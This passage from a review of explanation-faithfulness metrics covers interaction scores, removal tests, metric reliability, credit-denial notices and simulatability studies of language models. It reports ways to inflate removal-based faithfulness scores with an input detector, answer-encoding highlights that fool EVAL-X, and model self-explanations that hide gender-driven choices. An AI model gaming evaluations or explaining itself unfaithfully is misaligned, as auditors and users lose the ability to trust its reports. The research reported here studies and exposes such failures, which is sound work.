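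The choice of index can change the scores a great deal. Tsai and colleagues imagine a team of 11 in which each member adds one unit of output and friction between each pair removes 0.2 units, except that a person working alone produces nothing. Five people produce 3 units, and all 11 produce zero. An older index, Shapley-Taylor, meets the four conditions but gives every person and every pair a score of zero, as if nobody had any effect. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19.

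Faithfulness in this sense is about the model's behaviour. Most of the subsets are sentences with many words missing, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies in full.

### Longer inputs and larger combinations

Muschalik and colleagues measured how R² changes as the largest scored group grows from one feature to all of them. In several real applications, adding pairs to single features improved R² strongly. Larger groups generally improved it further, and scoring every possible group reproduces the model's outputs exactly. Faith-Shap improved at every step because it optimizes this measure, but some other indices sometimes did not. Where a model depended on one large combination, small groups reconstructed its outputs poorly.

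Explanations that score combinations of words can contain a very large number of scores, since a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Muschalik and colleagues warn that such explanations may overload users and lead them to misread the model. Computing the scores exactly also requires running the model on every subset of the words, which is impossible for a text of that length.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that only a few combinations matter, which makes it possible to search inputs of about 1,000 parts. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although masking "never" alone turns the model's prediction negative. SPEX identified the double negative. In another test, GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time on a version of the trolley problem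 in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) followed up with *ProxySPEX*, which needed about a tenth as many model runs. It relies on their finding that, in language models, important large combinations of inputs usually contain important smaller ones. Its reconstructions were about 15 to 25% more faithful than those of a simple model fitted with one weight per feature. They chose that baseline because Shapley values had done much worse in earlier tests, with an R² below zero, which means that always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

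The choice of subsets probably explains part of that poor result. The weights behind Shapley values are largest for subsets with nearly all or nearly none of the words. For a 100-word text, all the one-word subsets together get about 25 times as much weight as all the 50-word subsets together. The tests masked words at random, so most test inputs kept about half the words. As with infidelity, an R² is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the evaluator used.

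ProxySPEX finds combinations by training a set of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs and reading the interactions off the trees. The trees' interactions may differ from those of the explained model. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) add a correction based on the trees' errors, and their method had the lowest error of those compared across 54 datasets. But the correction becomes noisier as the input and the combinations grow, and can then make the estimates worse. They recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, so for a long text, a user is usually looking at the trees' interactions.

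### Comparing words, pairs and phrases

Sun and colleagues tested whether naming combinations improves an explanation in practice by comparing explanations built from single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (unbroken stretches of text). They return to the Los Angeles County example, where a single-token explanation might highlight words such as "California" and "USA" separately, while a token-pair explanation might join "USA" in the claim to "California" in the evidence.

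The study tested two small language models, BERT and BART, on fact-checking and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Sun and colleagues produced each kind of explanation with three techniques, based on Shapley values, the model's attention weights and integrated gradients. The combinations of model, task and technique gave 12 comparisons between the three kinds of explanation. For spans, an algorithm grouped strongly connected tokens and averaged their pair scores.

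To delete the same amount of text for every kind of explanation, Sun and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in each input's top three span pairs. If there were 14, for example, they also took the top 14 single tokens, and enough token pairs to cover 14 tokens. They then replaced the chosen tokens with placeholders and recorded whether the predicted class changed. To test sufficiency, they replaced all the other tokens instead.

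Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 cases and token pairs in the other 5. Spans were never best, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the extra words that make a phrase readable but do not affect the prediction. Spans had the best sufficiency in 7 cases and single tokens in 3. But spans and token pairs did not reliably beat randomly chosen text on the fact-checking task, so ranking first on that task is weak evidence of faithfulness.

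To measure simulatability, Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's answers, with or without explanations in its input. Spans helped most in 9 of the 12 cases, by up to 7.9 points of F1, a measure of accuracy, but the largest single gain, 8.3 points, came from a single-token explanation. For BERT, spans were best in 5 of 6 cases when the explanations marked words in place, but in only 2 when the same explanations followed the input as a list.

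Spans also agreed best with the combinations that human annotators had marked, which is evidence about plausibility. The highest agreement was 57%, on the sentence task with BERT, where random span pairs reached 34%. Token pairs based on Shapley values agreed with the annotators only 4% of the time on fact-checking with BERT, compared with 10% for random pairs. Spans and single tokens scored about the same on complexity, which measures how evenly an explanation spreads importance over its parts. Token pairs usually spread it more evenly, which may make them harder to understand.

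### What equal size leaves untested

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment equalizes only the number of tokens and splits combinations into individual tokens. The evaluator deletes the same two words whether an explanation names the pair "not, worth" or lists "not" and "worth" separately, so the test cannot reward an explanation for pairing the right words.

Comprehensiveness can even give a lower score to an explanation that names a combination. In the film review, deleting "not" and "worth" lowers the output by 0.40, while deleting "dull" and "not" lowers it by 0.70, although "dull" and "not" are partly redundant. Deleting "not" already breaks up the phrase "not worth", so deleting "worth" as well has little further effect. Comprehensiveness therefore tends to give higher scores to words that work separately, which may be another reason spans did badly on it.

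The simulatability test did preserve the pairings, because both words in a pair had the same mark. But the study had no control that put the same words in the wrong pairs, so the benefit could come from the choice of words alone.

Some of the pair scores do not measure joint action. The Shapley-based method scores a pair by averaging how much each token matters when the other is present. In a model that only adds up separate contributions, every interaction is zero, but two important tokens would still get a high pair score. For the film review, the formula gives "dull" and "not" a positive score of 0.12, although their interaction is −0.125.

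Checking a named pair directly takes four runs of the model: one on the whole input, two with one member of the pair deleted each time, and one with both deleted. For "not" and "worth" in the full review, those runs give the interaction of 0.25 calculated above. The same check works for two phrases, although deleting whole phrases may make the input even less like the model's training data.

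## Why faithfulness scores disagree, and how the scores are tested

Chan and colleagues applied four attribution methods to a small model's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The explanation from LIME, a widely used method, ranked last on sufficiency but first on the share of words an evaluator must delete before the predicted class changes. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagreed in the same way about "dull" and "not" in the film-review example. A developer choosing between explanations needs to know whether one of the scores is faulty or the scores measure different things.

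### Three choices in every score

In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proposed a common way to write down faithfulness scores. Anyone who designs a score has to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight existing scores in these terms, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Here are five of them:

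| Score | Inputs compared with the original | What counts in favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | many randomly changed versions | the importance numbers predict the change in output closely | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | versions without random, equally sized sets of features | larger predicted falls go with larger observed falls | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | one version without the rationale | the output falls a lot | none needed |
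| AOPC | versions without the top feature, the top two, and so on | the output falls a lot | average |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | the output stays high | none needed |

AOPC and comprehensiveness use the same rule for judging a comparison and differ only in how many comparisons they make. The scheme covers only scores that run a fixed model on changed inputs, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model.

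Shanklin and colleagues sort the eight scores into three groups. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test correspondence, which is whether the importance numbers match the observed changes in output. Comprehensiveness and AOPC test dependence, which is whether the output changes when the evaluator disturbs the features the explanation names. Sufficiency and the insertion curve test retained support, which is whether the named features are enough to keep the output high.

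Two scores are "rank-non-equivalent" if there is at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations that they rank in strictly opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a single invented model. It has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The evaluator treats the two highest-scoring features as the rationale and computes infidelity from single deletions:

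| Importance numbers | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one score, and the one with a perfect infidelity score is worst on the other two. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output. But one constructed case is enough to prove rank non-equivalence, so the proof doesn't show how often the scores conflict on real models.

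### Three readings of the disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such conflicts and defend the third. Researchers may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do with fairness. They may agree on exactly what to measure but use procedures with different errors. Or they may share the general requirement that an explanation describe the model's behaviour accurately, but this requirement does not specify what the explanation has to get right.

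Their main argument is that nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate before deciding what it claims. Suppose the invented lender's rationale for its refusal is just "missed payment". This is true if it means that the refusal depended on the missed payment, because the applicant would otherwise have got the loan. It is false if it means that a missed payment was enough for a refusal, because the model also requires a low income before it refuses. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. An attribution is just as ambiguous, because its numbers may be predictions, a ranking, or only a way of selecting the top few features.

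The four-feature example is good evidence against the view that the scores measure one quantity with error, because the scores disagree even though every output is known exactly. Errors can also occur, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of filler for deleted features is part of what a score measures or a source of error.

Shanklin and colleagues have a weaker case against rival concepts of faithfulness. They point out that all eight scores test an explanation against the model's outputs, but their scheme excludes any score that doesn't. Someone who requires an explanation to match the model's internal steps does hold a rival concept. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. For chains of thought, Sun likewise concludes that current scores measure different notions of faithfulness, and recommends clarifying what each one measures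 instead of searching for a universal score.

If they are right, merging scores from different groups can do harm. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" whenever a graph (a set of points joined by lines) contains at least one line. For a graph with many lines, an explanation that names one of them is perfectly sufficient, but its necessity is zero because the answer stays "yes" when that line is removed. A common combined score takes the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero. The explanation would have to list every line in the graph to score above zero.

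### Reliability

A score can also measure its target poorly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrowed reliability tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners rank the same candidates alike. A score has to be reliable to be valid, though it may be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

One study ranked several explanation methods for one image classifier separately on each of 10,000 small photographs. The methods included an edge detector, which marks outlines in the photograph and ignores the classifier. Agreement between the rankings was low. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every photograph and 0 means chance, AOPC, a score based on deleting pixels, reached at most 0.48, while researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector's consistently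 low rank. Without the edge detector, agreement fell to 0.37, and filling the deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered it further, to 0.13.

The scores also agreed poorly with one another. One score measures how well each pixel's importance correlates with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Its correlation with AOPC ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method. Two versions of AOPC that differed only in the filler had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77.

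The most damaging result came from deleting the least important pixels first instead of the most important. If an explanation is good, these deletions should barely change the output. The edge detector was among the best methods on this test, and the methods that had done best under ordinary AOPC did badly. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low values to large patches of uniform colour, and painting those patches with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs. Even if different scores test different claims, the edge detector's high score is wrong, because an edge detector contains no information about the classifier.

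Low agreement between photographs is harder to interpret, because one method may really be more faithful for frogs and another for trucks. An accurate score would then also rank the methods differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues used one classifier and one task, and they present their results as proof that scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. They had first tried to test validity directly, using artificial images for which they knew the correct heat map. This worked only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to the more complex model.

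### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues tested something closer to validity. They define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

diagnosticity = P(the score ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To estimate this, they needed pairs in which they already knew the better explanation. They took u from an established attribution method and made v by giving every word a random importance number. Using three text datasets and two models, BERT and a simpler network called a CNN, they built 8,000 pairs for each combination. The table gives the averages over the datasets, along with the number of times the evaluator has to run the model for one explanation:

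| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation as words are deleted | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

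The last row looks worse than guessing because ties count as failures. Deleting one word rarely changes the class, so both explanations usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which gave the best results and need little computation. Even so, these two ranked the random explanation at least as high as the other in about a quarter of the pairs.

The test has several weaknesses, most of which come from using random explanations as the unfaithful ones. Developers usually need to tell two serious methods apart, which is much harder than telling a serious method from random numbers. The "faithful" and "unfaithful" labels can also be wrong. Chan and colleagues prove that if the chance of a wrong label is below ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε. But nobody knows how large ε is, because finding out would require the measure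 of faithfulness that is missing. The choice of "faithful" methods probably also favors some scores. One of those methods rates each word's importance by how much the probability falls when that word is deleted, and comprehensiveness is then computed by deleting the words with the largest falls.

Random explanations also differ from real ones in shape. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked pixels in photographs in the order given by Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, and then in random order. At first the classifier's output fell faster with the random order. Grad-CAM marks connected regions, while random masking scatters isolated holes over the whole picture. To separate the effect of location from that of scatter, they also masked pixels at random within the region that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the output faster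 than either of the other orders, so both location and scatter mattered. Whether a score rejects random explanations may therefore depend partly on their shape.

Chan and colleagues suggest replacing the random baseline with simple models, such as linear regression, whose correct explanations are known. This would fix the labels, but a score that works on a linear model may not work on a large network.

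### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanation methods rather than scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They looked for heat maps that stay the same when the network's learning is removed. In one check, they replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heat maps with the old. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labeled "shirt", and trained a network to memorize them, which meant it could not learn the true relation between pictures and labels.

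Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces cleaner-looking maps, failed. Its maps hardly changed even after every layer was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after much of the network was random, but the signs of the numbers changed almost at once, which a person judging the maps by eye would have missed. A correlation that took the signs into account fell to zero.

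Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's outcome depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so correct maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, in which case their similarity would not mean the method was at fault. They designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. For example, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify the pair by only one of them. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for an untrained one, so it passed the test.

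Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check, even when carried out carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They do not conclude that guided backpropagation is faithful. A method that used the network's learned numbers only as the seed for a random pattern would pass, because it would produce a new map for every network. The check can rule out a method for a given task, but passing it does not show that the method's maps are correct.

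### Raising a score without a better explanation

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can greatly raise removal scores without changing any explanation. The method works because inputs with missing words are easy to recognize. A detector placed in front of the explained model passes whole inputs through, and the model answers them as usual. When the input is only a rationale, the system reports full confidence in the original class, and when the rationale is missing, it reports zero confidence in that class.

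On film reviews, the trick did not change the model's accuracy, but it raised the comprehensiveness of rationales based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly chosen rationales from 0.01 to 0.65. The best result for any method without the trick was 0.38, so by this score, random words with the trick were more faithful than any method's explanations without it.

The trick works by changing the model, so it matters to an auditor when the same company supplies both the model and the explanations. The company can choose how its system behaves on inputs that only an auditor would send. Researchers who compare explanation methods on a model that nobody has tampered with don't face this problem. The inflated score is correct in a narrow sense, since the system's output does collapse without the rationale, but it doesn't measure how the system handles whole reviews.

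Researchers had already proposed a score called EVAL-X to detect systems that encode their answer in which words they highlight, for instance by highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator trained on partial inputs. Hsia and colleagues found that two simple schemes for encoding the answer this way got the best possible EVAL-X scores.

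### Credit-denial notices

These tests cannot determine which score a lender should use, because a score can be reliable and hard to game but still test a claim that the reader of the explanation does not care about. Shanklin and colleagues show how far a real setting can narrow the choice of score, using the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules requires the principal reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help, and it does not prescribe a method for choosing them. One of its examples picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who had narrowly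 passed, and another uses the average of all applicants. In 2025 the bureau withdrew its separate guidance on complex algorithms, but the requirement to give accurate reasons still applies.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The model estimates an applicant's risk of default. The procedure has four steps:

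1. Group related entries on the form into factors that a notice could name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference in risk score between the applicant and the reference profile among the factors, using a form of Shapley value.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, when the number of reasons is fixed, this procedure always selects the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. A lender who adopts the procedure therefore also adopts a faithfulness score from the correspondence group, perhaps without noticing, and has to justify the choices built into that score.

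The choice of reference profile can change which reason ranks first. Suppose that, in another invented model, each missed payment adds 1 point of risk and each $10,000 of income removes half a point. An applicant has two missed payments and earns $30,000. Compared with someone who has no missed payments and earns $90,000, her income accounts for 3 points of her extra risk and her missed payments for 2, so income ranks first. Compared with someone who barely qualified, with no missed payments and an income of $40,000, her income accounts for half a point and her missed payments still account for 2, so missed payments rank first.

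A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, partly to show applicants where they fell short. This clearly favours a reference close to the line between approval and refusal, as does the regulators' example of people who had just passed. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for every factor.

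The setting gives much less guidance about factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently:

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
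| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, even though fixing either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the utilization figure was wrong, she would have no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would avoid this problem, but only because the example has just four factors.

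Ranking factors by the last column would fail in other cases. Suppose a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. One reason to divide the joint effect is to avoid counting the same points twice. The rules require the principal reasons but don't define how to rank factors that interact, so either approach remains open. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley values here must also justify why shares of responsibility should decide what applicants learn. They leave the procedure's other choices, such as the use of a correlation, to later work.

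Grouping the entries creates another problem, because a group's Shapley value can be exactly right without identifying the entry that a notice should name (*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 2026). A large value for revolving credit, such as credit cards, may come from high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant who reads only "revolving credit" cannot tell whether to pay off debt or ask for a higher limit.

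## Scores based on predicting the model's behaviour

An evaluator can also test an explanation by giving it to an observer, asking the observer to predict the model's output on some input, and then running the model to check. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the output with the explanation's help. The test works for both written reasons and importance numbers, so it can compare different forms of explanation. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare feature attributions put into words with a model's own written reasons.

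The invented lender's model refused an applicant who had missed a payment and earned $25,000. Suppose an observer must predict the decision for the same applicant with an income of $45,000. Knowing about the refusal is little help on its own. If an explanation names both the missed payment and an income below $30,000, the observer can correctly predict an approval. If it names only the missed payment, the observer will probably predict a refusal and be wrong. The shorter explanation contains nothing false, so a prediction test can penalize omissions as well as errors.

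### Measuring the gain

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two such tasks for people. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the counterfactual task easier to score by having the evaluator edit the input. Their test has four steps:

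1. The observer sees an input, the correct answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input.
2. The observer predicts the model's output on the edited version.
3. The observer sees the same items again, now with an explanation of the original output, and predicts again.
4. The evaluator subtracts the first accuracy from the second.

The subtraction matters because people can often guess what a model will do without any explanation. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so that observers could not succeed just by solving the task themselves. They required a prediction for every item, because an explanation that applied to only a few inputs might otherwise look better than it was.

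One study tested five explanation methods with students, using film reviews and census records. Only 2 of the 20 comparisons it reports showed a statistically significant improvement, and about one in 20 would be expected to by chance.

### Explanations that give away the answer

When the observer predicts the output for the same input that the explanation is about, the explanation can help simply by restating the output. For example, "The model called this review negative because it is a negative review" makes the prediction easy but gives no reason. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They used a trained language model as the observer and counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone.

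By this test, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% of the time on a task about how two sentences relate. Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault, because a good reason often points to its conclusion. But they wanted to know whether the rest of the explanation helped, so they averaged the gain separately for the two groups:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

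Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points. In the sentence task, one system's explanations let the observer predict 93.7% of its outputs, but the system's adjusted score was −15.8 points because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer.

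A drawback of the adjustment is that 10 explanations in the invented case count for as much as the other 90. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) warn in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that frequent leakage can overwhelm the correction. A simpler remedy is to reveal the original output from the start and test the observer on a different input, as Hase and Bansal did in their counterfactual test, so that an explanation adds nothing by restating the output.

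### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for sparrows and penguins too. If it answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins, half of the reader's expectations are right. The model is correct about penguins, but its explanation led the reader to expect the opposite answer.

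Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation lets people infer the model's outputs on such related inputs. Chen and colleagues measure it with two scores:

precision = share of the inferred outputs that match the model's actual outputs

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions for which the explanation implies an output

Precision counts only the questions to which the explanation implies an answer, so a very narrow explanation can be perfectly precise. Generality measures how varied those questions are. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork". The two scores were almost uncorrelated in the experiments, so an evaluator needs both.

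GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations. To check the score, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

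The 80% figure is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations. Some errors may also reflect what the model knows rather than how it reasons. If the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect a "yes" for pigs. A model that wrongly classes pigs as herbivores could answer "no" and still be following its explanation. Chen and colleagues told people to use their own knowledge in such cases, since checking the model's knowledge for every question would have taken too long.

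### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put back the comparison with no explanation and adjusted for how much room there was to improve. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain or NSG, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the prediction errors. If accuracy started at 0.90, the same rise would give an NSG of 0.90. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

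The study covered 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whom a self-driving car should hit. The questions came in 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Five other language models, or in a few cases the same ones, acted as predictors. They saw both questions and the explained model's answer to the first, and predicted its answer to the second with and without the explanation.

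For six of the datasets, Mayne and colleagues took both questions in a pair from existing records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age range and cholesterol level. The employee records were synthetic. They generated the self-driving-car dilemmas separately. They used existing records because having a language model edit the questions had produced impossible cases, such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Allowing two features to change also tests whether an explanation covers factors that act together.

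Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 0.11 and 0.37. The table gives a selection, averaged over the five predictors:

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 |

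The very smallest models did badly, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently score higher, and one of the smaller models had the top score. Scores also differed widely between tasks. NSG was 0.43 for predicting diabetes but only 0.06 for the self-driving-car dilemmas, where every Gemma 3 model had a negative score.

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this part for two models by asking them each question many times. A predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for the other. The actual scores were about 0.35, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

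### Explanations borrowed from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stressed her low salary and junior position. In the second question, she had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when given its own explanation, but not when given the other model's.

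Most cases were less extreme. Averaged by family, NSG was between 0.30 and 0.36 with self-explanations and between 0.28 and 0.33 with borrowed ones. The difference was statistically clear in every family, but borrowed explanations still gave about 90% of the benefit. This may be partly because different models often have similar reasons for the same answer, so an explanation borrowed from one model can be largely true of another.

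Another possible reason is that the predictors expected too many changes when they had no explanation. When the explained model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20%. An explanation could have produced some of this reduction just by making the original answer seem well supported, without revealing much about the model.

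Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, meaning information that an outside observer cannot get. The comparison does not establish this, because the borrowed explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers and had not studied the explained model. An outsider that had studied it might have done as well.

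Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a test that comes closer to this. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. The models answered yes-or-no questions about specific changes rather than writing explanations, so the result weakens the claim of privileged access but doesn't refute it.

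### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading it. Between 5 and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, with rates of 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The label is a little too strong, because the count includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

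In one example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, which would kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explained that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the men and women changed places, both models chose to swerve.

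A reader who believed the explanations would have expected the car to continue both times. Only the genders changed, so they are the most likely cause of the switch. Each model answered each version only once, so a single switch could be chance, but two models are less likely to switch in the same direction by chance.

The income task offers little evidence that models generally conceal the influence of race or sex. Highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the factors most relevant to the task. Individual cases can still be worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married and a low one for a divorced black woman with the same job and education, and its explanation of the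 first prediction mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed at once, the pair doesn't show which one affected the predictions.

### Useful predictions from a false account

Simulatability measures only behavioural faithfulness, so a false account of the model's process can still score well. Suppose another lender's model ignores income and refuses applicants from certain postcodes, where most people have low incomes. An explanation that falsely blames low income will still help an observer predict many of the model's decisions. Comparing the decisions for two applicants who differ only in income would reveal the error, but an evaluator who relies on existing records may have few such pairs. Realistic questions make the test more relevant to ordinary use, but they also preserve the correlations that can help a false explanation score well.

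A true explanation can also score zero, because the gain depends on how much the explanation adds to what observers already know, as well as on whether it is correct. If observers already predict a model's behaviour perfectly, no explanation can improve their accuracy, and the NSG formula divides by zero.

The difference between behaviour and process becomes more important when developers train models to score well. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for chains of thought that let another language model predict their answers to related questions. When a chain of thought failed, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that the predictor got the answer right, and the successful version became training data. This method selects text that predicts the model's answers without checking whether the text describes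 the computation that produced them.

The training raised a combined measure of detection and false alarms by 35 points in tests with planted hints, but it raised the predictor's accuracy by only 2 points in tests with more general changes to the questions.

### The choice of predictor

A weak predictor has more to learn from an explanation than one that can already anticipate the model's answers. The five predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues differed considerably:

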